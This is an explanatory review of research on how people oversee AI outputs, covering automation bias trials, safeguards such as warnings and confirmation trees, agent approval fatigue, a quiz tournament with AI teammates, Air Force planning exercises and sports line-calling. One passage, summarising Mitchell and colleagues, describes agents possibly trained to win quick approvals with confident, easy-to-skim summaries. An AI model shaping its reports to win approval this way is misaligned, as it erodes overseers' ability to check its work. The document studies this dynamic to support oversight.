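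The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrate from a list of about ten. A simulated AI named the right ingredient 75% of the time. For comparison, people also did the task without AI, or with the AI's suggestion and explanation on the screen from the start.

| Share of right answers | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | The three designs |
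|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| On all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs helped people catch the AI's errors, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI on the questions the AI got wrong. The designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than simply waiting.

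Overall accuracy hardly changed. Judging from the averages, people's accuracy on questions the AI got right fell from about 72% to 67%. Because the AI was wrong a quarter of the time, this loss roughly cancelled the gain on questions it got wrong. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right 95% of the time, the three designs would lower their overall accuracy from about 69% to 65%. This is a rough extrapolation from rounded figures, but it shows how much the designs' overall effect depends on the AI's error rate.

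The AI's mistakes were also easy to check. It went wrong when it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate, and the screen listed the ingredients it had recognised. Anyone who compared the list with the photograph could have seen that the potatoes, for example, were missing. Few people did, so an easy check is of little use if nothing prompts people to make it.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people did better on the AI's wrong answers when they liked and trusted the design less. On the full task, which included choosing a substitute ingredient, the designs clearly helped only people who enjoy mental effort.

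Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three designs of this kind did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Judging first did not help the heart-sound participants either. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much interruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse.

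If people make their own judgment before seeing the machine's answer, the task takes about as long as it would without a machine, so most of the time saved is lost. For a job like route-finding, making that judgment first is impossible.

### Warnings and nudges

Warnings are an easy safeguard to add. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested several warnings in three experiments. Participants classified images of made-up tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. An AI helped with the first 60 images and made the same kind of mistake each time it was wrong. Participants then classified another 25 images alone, which showed whether they had picked up the AI's bias.

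In the first experiment, each of 175 students heard either that the AI was wrong 20% of the time, that it was right 80% of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. The two figures are equivalent, but people who heard about the errors followed fewer wrong suggestions and picked up less of the bias. In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be wrong or biased also reduced the bias. In the third, people who worked without AI made fewer errors than people who had both the AI and the warning.

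The warning worked poorly, even though people could do the task well unaided. When people can't work out the data themselves in time, they would lose far more by giving up the machine. A general warning also doesn't identify which outputs are wrong.

Qazi and colleagues tried to supply that clue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 physicians with AI training the same kind of test as in their earlier trial, this time using ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations with serious errors in three of the six cases for both groups. One randomly chosen group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a red, amber or green light and an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families.

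Reviewers who did not know which group a physician was in scored the reasoning. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most encouraging recent test of a warning, and it used physicians and a recent model, but the interval allows for a very small benefit. The researchers tested both parts of the nudge together, so the overall difference doesn't show whether the light did all the work. The nudge may also have led some physicians to ignore ChatGPT altogether. (In the team's earlier trial, only about 70% of physicians consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.)

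The bigger doubt is whether the lights would work on ChatGPT's own errors. The researchers planted the mistakes, so there was no particular reason for the other three models to make the same ones. But Kim and colleagues found that models share many natural errors, and a shared error could get a green light. Physicians who had learned to trust the lights might then check less than they would without them.

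### A second person when the first two disagree

In all of these designs, one person has to decide whether to believe the machine. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, avoid this with a procedure called a hybrid confirmation tree. For a question with two possible answers, it works like this:

1. A person and an AI answer separately.
2. If they agree, their answer stands.
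3. If they disagree, a second person decides.

Suppose a clinic has 1,000 photographs of moles to classify as harmless or suspicious. Each person is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and all their errors are independent. The first person and the AI are both right on 720 photographs and both wrong on 20, and nobody looks at any of these again. They disagree on the other 260. The second person gets 80% of those right, or 208, so the clinic ends up with 720 + 208 = 928 right answers. The AI alone would get 900. If *p* is a person's accuracy and *q* is the AI's, the general formula is

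accuracy = *pq* + *p*[*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*]

Berger and his co-authors tested the procedure on ten existing datasets containing over 41,000 human decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest. They combined the AI's answers with those of every possible pair of people who had worked without it, then compared the results with those of people who had seen the AI's advice. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the data. It also beat advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and lost in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where people's unaided accuracy was 51%, so the second person did little better than chance.

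But when the AI was wrong, the tree was right 11.9 percentage points less often than people with advice. It made up for this by being right 10.4 points more often when the AI was right, which was 77% of the time. People who disagreed with correct advice adopted it only 34% of the time, whereas the second person in the tree sided with the AI in 71% of such cases. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. Many people seem to get the same cases wrong as the machine does, so the example is optimistic in treating their errors as independent.

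By these averages, the tree was about 77% accurate overall, roughly the same as the AI alone. The tree beat the AI on tasks where advised people already did. On other tasks, it mostly limited how much people worsened the AI's results.

The tree needed a second person to settle disagreements in 22% to 49% of cases, so comparing it with advised people, who worked alone, is a little unfair. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the most skilled person for the disagreements. When the second person was one of the weaker performers, the tree did worse than advice. Nobody in the ten datasets worked in a tree, and a second person who knows that a colleague and an AI have disagreed may decide differently from someone who doesn't know this.

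### Letting the machine decide when it is confident

Selective assistance saves human effort by letting the machine decide the cases on which it is confident and showing people only the rest. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025, revised August 2026) worked out how confident the machine should be before it decides a case alone, then tested their answer.

Participants judged whether statements were true or false, with help from GPT-4o. Let *x* be the AI's probability that a statement is true. If its confidence is calibrated and it always picks the likelier answer, it is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. Let *V*(*x*) be the chance that a person who sees *x* gives the right answer. The machine should then decide when

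max(*x*, 1 − *x*) > *V*(*x*)

As a made-up example, suppose people who see *x* = 0.95 are right 88% of the time. The AI alone would be right 95% of the time, so it should decide. If people who see *x* = 0.60 are right 72% of the time, the statement should go to a person. The rule doesn't depend on why people make mistakes, so the researchers could estimate *V* from one experiment and use it to predict how well other arrangements would work. They tested five arrangements in a second experiment, and all their predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the results.

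The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and had people decide the rest with its probability shown. It did significantly better than the AI alone. Hiding the probability made no statistically detectable difference, because the probability gives people little information when the AI's confidence is low. So nearly all of the benefit came from dividing the cases between the AI and people, rather than from having them work on a case together.

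People put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction, but this only slightly reduced the quality of their own information. They mainly erred by giving the AI's prediction too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues trace this almost entirely to overconfidence. People judged the AI's reliability about right but overestimated their own. If that holds elsewhere, people need feedback on how often they are right themselves, as well as a more accurate description of the machine.

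This gain is much larger than the 0.4 points Xu and colleagues got from similar rules. The method depends on the machine's confidence separating its right answers from its wrong ones, and on people being more accurate than the machine when it is unsure. The second condition is getting harder to meet. Agarwal and his co-authors estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They calculated this from the earlier *V*, without a new experiment.

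Selective assistance also means accepting some errors in advance. If the machine decides 800 cases at an average confidence of 95%, about 40 of its answers will be wrong, and nobody will look at them. There may be many more if a faulty input makes its answers wrong without lowering its confidence. An organisation could guard against that by having people judge a random sample of the high-confidence cases, though this would use up some of the time saved.

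### Confidence and explanations on the screen

Showing the machine's confidence can help when a person has to make every decision. In the fact-checking experiment, people who saw the AI's probability did better than people who didn't, and a simpler three-level signal worked about as well. But when Buçinca and her co-authors added a confidence figure to the AI's uncertain suggestions, people did no better than with the explanation alone.

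A confidence display helps people catch errors when it shows which outputs are more likely to be wrong, and calibration alone doesn't ensure this. A machine that is right 90% of the time and always reports 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its display gives people no reason to check one output before another. Suppose instead that it reports 99% confidence on 800 outputs and 54% on another 200, and both figures are accurate. It is still right about 90% of the time, but about 92 of its 100 errors are among the 200 doubtful outputs. A person with time to check 200 outputs can find most of the errors.

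Explanations can raise trust in wrong answers as well as right ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested how people used advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. The experiment varied how finely the AI broke down its advice and whether it explained the advice in words. These changes affected how often people followed the AI, but not how well they told right advice from wrong. An override was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to fix one, so participants would have done better never to override the AI.

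The format can matter, though. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports large differences between several formats in radiology. Physicians who saw a model's standard answer were 5.0 percentage points more accurate than those without advice, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but either difference could be due to chance.

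Explanations seem to protect people mainly when checking the explanation takes less effort than solving the problem, as with a path drawn through a large maze. In *AI Watchdog*, people who saw a partial solution accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and those who saw the complete solution accepted fewer still.

### Do AI agents weaken the people who supervise them?

All of these trials involved single answers. An AI agent, a program that uses other software to carry out a task in many steps, may ask its user to approve dozens of actions in an afternoon. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer".

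They argue that an agent produces plans, commands and reports faster than anyone can read them, so users approve requests without paying much attention. Users also lose practice, as Bainbridge warned, and lose track of what is going on, which makes the next request harder to judge. Developers may then treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train the agent to get more of them, for instance with confident summaries that are easy to skim. Approval would become even quicker, and the cycle would repeat.

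The evidence is stronger for some parts of this argument than for others. Many users report growing tired of approving requests, and supervisors of older automation had the same trouble. The evidence on lost skill is mixed, as the colonoscopy studies showed. Mitchell and colleagues describe the training cycle only as a possibility. It is plausible because nobody has to intend it, but confirming it would require showing that agents' summaries change as their users become less careful, and that training on approvals causes the change.

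They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They say that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while the work is still going on. That difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. They answer the objection that better tools will solve the problem by saying that a tired person can ignore even a good explanation.

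Their remedies fall into six groups, and researchers have tested some of them on single answers.

| Group | Examples | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Recording one's own view first; choosing whether to see the machine's; stating what evidence would change one's mind | Mixed for the first two |
| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do unasked; reviewing related changes together; automatic checks of whatever needs no judgement | The nudge trial tested something close to an automatic check |
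| Monitoring | Timing reviews; counting overrides; planting known errors | Experiments use planted errors to measure performance, which doesn't show that planting them improves it |
| Training | Regular work without AI; learning which errors to expect | After a 20-hour course, errors still misled physicians, but the trial had no untrained group |
| Workload | Breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks | None of the trials described here tested these |
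| Roles | Reviewers who know the subject, gain nothing from approval and get credit for careful work | In the large mazes, higher pay for right answers reduced over-reliance |

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose two forms of monitoring, which they present as new. One tracks whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise, and the other tracks whether the agent's style changes as reviewers tire. They call for trials of these remedies and acknowledge that monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. Reviewers may also start to game the measure, for example by leaving a page open longer without reading it.

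Planted errors seem the most useful of the untested remedies, because a manager can use them to estimate what share of errors a reviewer catches, which is otherwise very hard to know. But the estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 6 out of 10, the true rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%, and if they catch 60 out of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. The planted errors also have to resemble the machine's real ones, and someone has to remove any the reviewer misses before they do damage.

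### Matching the safeguard to the output

People can rarely do a full calculation before seeing the machine's answer, but they can often make a rough estimate. The pump user with a 60 g meal and a ratio of 10 g per unit can expect a dose of about 6 or 7 units before looking at the screen. A suggestion of 10 would then prompt the user to recheck the carbohydrate entry. None of the trials above tested this, and a rough estimate won't catch small errors. Catching those requires a second calculation from separately entered data, or software that compares the inputs. Such software would have caught the wrong weight at Melbourne, where a confidence figure would not have helped.

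For retrieved facts, the best safeguard is a link to the exact passage, as in the default-judgment trial by Worledge and colleagues. Software can first reject sources that don't exist, so people have more time to read the real ones. An indicator light based on other models' answers is a poor substitute because models share many errors. Asking a second person to vote on whether a court judgment exists makes no sense when either person could look it up.

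Model inferences are the hardest to check, because there may be nothing to look up. If people can make a reasonable judgement unaided in the time available, the confirmation tree is worth trying. If the machine's confidence has proved reliable on similar cases, selective assistance will probably take less effort. Where people are close to guessing, as they were with the hotel reviews, adding a second person or making the first think harder is unlikely to help. An organisation then has to decide from the machine's record whether to use it, and keep checking that record against what happens.

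## Why are the limits learned where mistakes are cheap, and what has been learned there?

In most jobs, it takes a long time to check whether a machine was right. A missed cancer, for example, may not show up for a year. A good machine also makes so few errors that they are hard to study. If it is wrong once in 1,000 cases, a hospital has to follow about 100,000 cases to collect 100 errors. A quiz setter who knows the machine's weak spots can write questions that it gets wrong four times in ten, so 250 questions are enough to collect the same number.

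In a game, researchers can also leave an error uncorrected and see how people respond. They couldn't write a wrong dose on a real patient's chart to see whether the nurse noticed. The quiz setter knows the right answer beforehand, and the players can hear it within seconds. The players then use the same machine in the next round, so researchers can compare early rounds with late ones to see whether people have learned when to trust it. Most of the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis didn't give people this chance to learn.

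Military exercises and professional sport have some of these advantages too, though planners have no answer sheet and athletes have a good deal to lose. (How far the lessons hold where mistakes cost more is a question for the next section.)

### A quiz with AI teammates

In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran two trivia tournaments, one in person and one online, with people and AI agents on the same teams. They chose trivia because its players know the task well and care about winning, whereas many laboratory studies ask online workers to judge things they know little about. The 23 players formed nine teams and played 24 games. They had competed for about three years on average, and several had appeared on national game shows.

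The game follows quizbowl, an academic quiz. Each game had 20 cycles, and each cycle opened with a "tossup", a question whose clues start out obscure and get easier. Anyone on either team, human or AI, could buzz in as soon as they thought they knew the answer. A right answer earned 10 points. A wrong answer before the end of the question lost 5 points and barred the whole team from answering that question.

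An AI teammate decided when to buzz, and the players heard its answer at the same moment as everyone else, so letting it play was delegation. A team that didn't trust an AI could "mute" it at the start of the game or between cycles, which silenced it on tossups for the rest of the game. One tossup began by describing a large-headed man in a multi-coloured top hat, and an AI buzzed in with "Willy Wonka", stating 90% confidence. The answer was Christ, and the request to mute that AI came immediately.

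The team that won the tossup got a "bonus", a question in three parts worth 10 points each. The players conferred and gave a guess, which the researchers recorded but did not score. The players were not told whether they were right. In the next step, adoption, they saw an answer, a confidence score and an explanation from each of their two AIs, then settled on a final answer. One bonus asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, and the players guessed nitrogen. One AI made an arithmetic error and answered carbon with 93% confidence, while the other answered nitrogen with 87%. The players kept their guess, which was right.

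Muted AIs still offered answers on the bonuses, so a team that distrusted an agent's timing could still use its answers there. Teams picked their AIs in a draft, with the lowest-scoring team choosing first. The teams knew the agents only by nicknames such as Magicarp and had to learn from play which ones were good.

Entrants in an open competition had built the agents from models such as GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, which are all several generations old by now. (Gor and colleagues count 16 agents but describe only eight systems for each kind of question.)

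### How well did the teams do?

| Answers to bonus questions | Share right |
|---|---|
| Players' first guess | 42.8% |
| One of the team's two AIs, picked at random | 59.4% |
| At least one of the two AIs | 77.6% |
| The players or at least one of the AIs | 81.2% |
| Final answer | 81.7% |

In most experiments where the machine is better than the people, the two together do worse than the machine alone. In this one, the players started well behind and finished 22 points ahead of a randomly picked AI. The final answers were right slightly more often than anyone's first answers, because teams sometimes worked out an answer that neither they nor the AIs had proposed. The researchers counted this in 5.5% of cases.

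Much of the gain didn't require players to spot errors. In about half of cases, they had no guess or weren't confident in the one they had, and they then adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

A randomly picked AI is also a weak baseline. The agents' accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so a team that always had the best agent and always adopted its answer might have come within a couple of points of 81.7%. No team could have arranged this, because only one team could draft a given agent at a time and nobody knew at first which was best. The result is good evidence that practised people can combine several advisers of uneven quality, but much weaker evidence that they could improve on a single excellent one.

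The setters left room for teamwork by writing questions meant to be hard for both people and AIs in different ways. AIs were supposed to struggle with indirect references, and people with precise facts. But 45% of the bonus questions were clearly harder for people, and only 11% were clearly harder for the AIs.

### When the AIs were wrong

Gor and colleagues report that teams failed to adopt a right AI answer in 3.9% of their opportunities, and gave up a right answer for a wrong one in 1.7%. These rates are much lower than those in the clinical experiments, partly because the denominators differ.

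The 3.9% seems to be a share of all wrong first guesses, including those where neither AI was right. At least one AI was right for about two-thirds of the wrong guesses, since (81.2 − 42.8) ÷ 57.2 = 0.67. Dividing 3.9% by 0.67 gives 5.8%. This nearly matches the 5.6% implied by another published figure, that players who were wrong adopted an available right answer 94.4% of the time.

The 1.7% is a share of 666 right first guesses, and in 604 of these at least one AI agreed with the players. A harder test came in the other 62, where neither AI did. Teams gave up the right answer in eight of those, or 12.9%. That is still a good record, because with both machines against them the players stood firm 87% of the time. (The text says that over-reliance rises above 10% when both AIs agree on a wrong answer. But the accompanying table shows no such error in 421 cases where the AIs agreed, so the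 text probably means the 12.9%.)

All these counts are a little uncertain. The researchers report 1,440 final answers, the most that 24 games with 20 three-part bonuses each can produce, but their table on reliance covers 1,664 first guesses (998 wrong and 666 right).

Players were much less likely to give up a wrong guess when an AI agreed with it. In 31 cases one AI agreed with the players' wrong guess while the other had the right answer, and the players kept their guess in 20 of them (64.5%). Gor and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. But the same table implies that exactly one AI agreed with a right guess at least 183 times (604 − 421). Leaving aside cases where nobody was right, a team that always kept a guess when exactly one AI agreed with it would have been right about six times in seven. The players may have been biased, but keeping the guess was also a good policy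 overall, even though it gave the wrong answer in those 31 cases.

The AIs' confidence scores were little help in choosing between conflicting answers. When players went by confidence, they were right 52.3% of the time according to the text and 54.5% according to a table. The second figure appears to be six decisions out of eleven, which is compatible with a true rate from about 23% to 83%. A better reason to distrust the scores is that different people built the agents and set their confidence in different ways, so one agent's 93% and another's 87% were not on the same scale, as the question about boron and fluorine showed.

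When the AIs disagreed, players who revised their answers mostly relied on their own knowledge of the subject, and were right about 91% of the time when they did. Occasionally they relied on an AI's explanation instead. On one question, one AI backed the players' guess with 95% confidence and the other disagreed with 80% confidence. The players correctly switched to the less confident AI's answer because its explanation cited the wording of the question.

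That habit can mislead, though. Players tended to pick explanations that contained quotation marks or repeated words from the question, and these features said little about whether the answer was right. Actual understanding of the question was a much better sign, but the players hardly responded to it. (A language model rated the understanding, so this comparison depends on its judgement.)

### When should a team mute its AI?

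Counting only the tossup points, an AI that is right with probability *p* is worth having if

10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) > 0

that is, if it is right more than a third of the time. The AIs' buzzes were right about 71% of the time, which makes each worth 5.6 points on average. But the players' buzzes were right 80% of the time and worth 7 points, so an AI could cost its team points by getting in first. Gor and colleagues estimate that muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, and that the teams made 79% of the gain open to someone who knew in advance how every question would go. The exception was a strong team that muted too readily. The estimate is rough, because nobody can know whether a player would have answered correctly after an AI had buzzed in with a wrong answer.

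Teams were worse at timing. Only 9% of mutes came at the ideal moment, while 73% came late and 18% early. Some lateness is unavoidable, because a team has no reason to distrust an agent until it sees the agent fail. The early mutes were further from the ideal moment than the late ones, at an average of 9.8 questions in a game of 20, apparently because teams lost trust in an agent after one or two bad answers.

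Gor and colleagues also write that the average mute came 3.4 questions earlier than ideal, which can't be right. The early mutes alone would make the average only 1.8 questions early (18% × 9.8), and the late mutes would move it later. If they meant "later", the late mutes came about seven questions late on average.

Because the same people did both jobs, the tournament could compare delegation with adoption, which few studies have done. The players were good at judging an answer on the screen but much worse at judging when to stop trusting an agent whose next answer they hadn't seen. Skill at trivia didn't predict skill at using the AIs. Middling teams came closest to relying on their AIs the right amount, while one strong team relied on them too little and one weak team too much.

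Teams improved over the tournament. Their error rate on bonuses fell from 28% to 18%. When their two AIs disagreed, they picked the right one 27.1% of the time at first, which is worse than chance, and 75.0% by the end. Every round had its own theme, such as music or spatial reasoning, so easier material may explain some of the improvement. But the players saw each AI's answers and soon learned the correct ones, and some of the improvement very likely came from that.

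### Battle plans in under a minute

A commander's problem, unlike a quiz question, can have more than one right answer. The commander may want a dozen workable plans but have time to draw up only two or three. In 2025 the US Air Force tested planning software in a series of two-week exercises called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Six companies and one military team built tools, and serving personnel worked on simulated problems.

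DASH 2, held in the summer, tested AI tools for matching weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as people working alone. The department describes their accuracy as "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and the department claims one adjustment would have raised that above 90%.

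Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, each problem would have 210 good options and 90 bad ones, and an officer who spent a minute on each option would need five hours to sort them. At that volume, sorting the options uses up the time saved in producing them unless the officer has a quick way to find a good one.

Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team behind the exercises, gave a more sober account in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the machine produced ten options in about eight seconds, while people produced three in 16 minutes. Ten to three is far below the other account's ratio of 30 to one, so the two accounts must be counting different things. But some of the machine's options weren't viable, such as using a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy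 weather. He expected people would have to check the options for the foreseeable future, and said that two weeks had left too little time to build in safeguards.

The cloud example shows a kind of error that a quiz can't produce. A plan may be sound on every factor it includes and still fail because of one it leaves out, and someone who checks only what is on the screen will find nothing wrong.

In DASH 3, held in September, people and tools planned whole courses of action, such as ways to get a bomber to its target with refuelling and air defence suppression. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), an official Air Force account, reports that the tools produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tools' plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

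The 97% is the top result, not the average. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the exercises, attributed it to one company's tool in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. Luck also inflates the best of several scores. If seven tools each had a true success rate of 85% and each produced 30 plans, the highest score would average about 93%.

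Ohlund said the organisers deliberately put the human participants under stress and gave them an hour for problems outside their normal training. Most knew air operations, but the problems also covered areas such as electronic warfare, and one participant had only two years' training. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, much of which people forgot or misremembered under pressure. The makers of the 97% tool had reworked the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form it could use. The comparison of 19 minutes with one minute does not count that preparation.

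The organisers also didn't fully build weather into DASH 3. People introduced it by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. The high score is therefore no evidence that the tools had overcome the kind of mistake Claude described after DASH 2.

Neither Henley nor Ohlund says how many plans the judges assessed, who the judges were, what counted as viable, whether the judges knew which plans came from a machine, or how the other tools scored. Henley reports that the officers' trust in the tools grew as they used them. One officer called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to build on. But neither account gives figures for how often officers rejected a bad machine plan or kept a good one, so nobody outside the exercise can know whether that trust was justified. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

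### Hawk-Eye and the missing error bars

In tennis the machine measures something that people can barely see. A 150 mph serve travels about 67 metres a second, so it would move 67 cm between pictures from a camera taking 100 a second. Hawk-Eye, the system most big tournaments use, combines pictures from several cameras, calculates the ball's path between pictures and works out where it landed. Spectators then see a clean animation of the ball touching or missing the line.

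In 2008 two Cardiff sociologists, Collins and Evans, objected in *You cannot be serious!* that the company behind Hawk-Eye gave the system's average error as 3.6 mm but did not publish how the errors were spread, or whether they were larger for fast shots. They calculated that if the errors followed a normal distribution (a bell curve), the standard deviation would be about 1.25 × 3.6 = 4.5 mm. One call in 20 would then be off by more than about 9 mm, and one in 100 by more than 11.7 mm.

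In the previous year's Wimbledon final, the umpire and Roger Federer both thought that a shot by Rafael Nadal had gone long. Nadal challenged, and Hawk-Eye put the ball 1 mm inside the court. Under Collins and Evans's assumptions, and without other evidence, a ball measured as 1 mm in has about a 41% chance of having been out. The chance is about 2% for a ball measured as 9 mm in, but the animation looks equally certain in both cases.

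According to Popular Science's *How Accurate Is Hawk-Eye, Tennis’s Ball-Caller?*, Hawk-Eye's inventors replied that the paper assumed a pattern of error that their system doesn't follow. The sociologists answered that they could use a better pattern only if the company disclosed it. A researcher writing in The Conversation describes repeatedly asking for the test data and being told each time that it was commercially sensitive. The company has since claimed a lower average error of 2.2 mm, which may well be true, but an average doesn't show how often the system is wrong by enough to change a call.

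The sport's own test didn't settle the question either. The International Tennis Federation told Collins and Evans that it tolerated a wrong call if the ball landed within 5 mm of the line's outer edge and the measurement was off by no more than 10 mm. A system could therefore report a ball that was 4 mm out as 2 mm in without failing the test. A full evaluation used about 80 to 120 bounces, and only around a tenth of them, or roughly 8 to 12, landed within that 5 mm.

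Collins and Evans wanted broadcasters to show an error bar around the ball, or a figure for how likely the machine was to be right. They also saw that the sport could avoid the question of accuracy by changing its rules. In cricket, a ball counts as hitting the wicket only if it dislodges a small piece of wood called the bail. Nobody calls the bail inaccurate when a ball brushes the wicket and the bail stays on, because the rules define a hit by whether the bail comes off. Tennis could likewise define "in" as whatever Hawk-Eye reports as in, and a call that seemed wrong would then count as bad luck rather than an error.

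One of the harder decisions in cricket is whether a ball that struck the batsman's leg would have gone on to hit the wicket. When Hawk-Eye's measurement is too close to be sure about, the umpire's original call stands. Hawk-Eye's founder says in Wisden's *Hawk-Eye inventor* (2024) that the rule was meant to win over umpires who feared having their mistakes exposed, not to allow for the machine's margin of error. It still has much the same effect as an error bar.

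### Three points without a line judge

Through 2024, Wimbledon had line judges, and players could have their calls reviewed with Hawk-Eye. In 2025 the tournament replaced the judges with a camera-based system for calling every line. On 6 July, in a match between Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova and Sonay Kartal, someone switched the tracking off by mistake. AP's *Wimbledon blames human error for a mistake by the tech* reports that it stayed off for three points before anyone noticed.

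The system announces only balls that are out, so as long as the balls landed in, nobody could have heard that it was off. Then a shot by Kartal landed clearly past the baseline, no call came, and Pavlyuchenkova stopped playing. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, could have called the ball out himself, but he decided to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her later that he thought the ball was out. She had been one point from winning the game and went on to lose it, though she won the match. She said the game had been "stolen" from her, according to BBC's *'Human error'*.

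The All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, blamed the operator. Its chief executive, Sally Bolton, added that two officials should have told Helwerth that the system was down, and insisted that the technology had worked "optimally". This is a narrow view, because the system is silent both when a ball is in and when the tracking is off, which makes this mistake easy to make, and the line judges who would have called the ball out were no longer there. The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off the tracking by hand, which deals with one cause of silence but not any others.

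RNZ (2025) reports that two days later the system wrongly called a fault in Taylor Fritz's match against Karen Khachanov, and the players replayed that point as well. For 2026, Wimbledon introduced video reviews of some umpires' decisions, such as whether a ball had bounced twice. But Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026) reports that players still could not challenge the machine's line calls.

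The quiz players could always see whether their AI had answered, so they couldn't make an error of omission like the one at Wimbledon. A display that showed "tracking on" after every shot would probably have prevented that error.

### Baseball puts a price on asking

In 2026, American baseball kept its human umpires but gave teams a limited number of challenges to have their calls checked by machine. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through the strike zone, an area above the plate that depends on the batter's height, and a ball if it didn't. The batter, catcher or pitcher can immediately challenge the call by tapping their cap or helmet, and Hawk-Eye cameras then decide it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when a challenge fails.

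Players made 10,557 challenges in the regular season, about 4.35 a game, and won 5,686 of them, or 54%, according to KSL's *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut*. Players challenge only the calls they doubt, so 54% is not the umpires' overall error rate. Catchers won 59% of their challenges, batters 49% and pitchers 40%. The Los Angeles Times' *Dodgers, Angels receive surprising report cards* (2026) attributes this order to how well each player sees the pitch: a catcher crouches motionless behind the plate, a batter stands to one side, and a pitcher is still moving after the throw.

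Neither the quiz players nor the Air Force officers paid anything to consult a machine. In baseball a failed challenge uses up a chance that the team may need later. If *p* is the chance that the call was wrong, *G* the gain from reversing it and *C* the value of the challenge that the team would otherwise lose, a player should challenge when

*pG* > (1 − *p*)*C*

Suppose a failed challenge loses a team 0.1 runs on average. A call worth 0.2 runs is then worth challenging if the player thinks the chance that the umpire was wrong is more than one in three. For a call worth 0.05 runs, the chance must be more than two in three. Atlanta's manager, Walt Weiss, gave his players the same rule: "the lower the leverage, the more certainty you have to have".

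The results fit the rule fairly well. Players won 61% of their challenges in the first three innings but only 40% in the ninth. The ninth is usually the last inning, so an unused challenge is nearly worthless by then, and it makes sense to try even one that will probably fail. The lower rate therefore doesn't show worse judgement. Baseball Reference's *2026 MLB Automated Ball-Strike (ABS) Challenge Analysis* (2026), which covers the season up to June, shows a similar drop when the most was at stake. Players won 46.5% of challenges in those situations and 51% to 57% in others.

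In the first two rounds of the playoffs, players won 71 of 121 challenges, or 59% (AP, *Hitters are winning more ABS challenges in the postseason*). That is higher than the regular season's 54%, but the difference is about what chance would produce.

With practice, players challenged more calls but did not clearly become more accurate. They made 3.76 challenges a game in March and 4.61 in September, while the monthly success rate moved between about 52% and 56% up to June, and the season finished at 54%. Players may still have improved if they were challenging more difficult calls as the year went on. Some never challenged a call, including Yandy Díaz of Tampa Bay, who came to bat 686 times.

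Managers had to judge how well their players chose challenges, and small samples could mislead them. The Dodgers' manager, Dave Roberts, barred Andy Pages from challenging during the playoffs. Pages had won 11 of his 25 challenges in the regular season, or 44%, compared with 49% for batters overall. But 11 wins in 25 is compatible with a true success rate from about 24% to 65%, and several teammates had done about as badly. Roberts may have had other reasons, but on those numbers the ban resembles an early mute in the trivia tournament.

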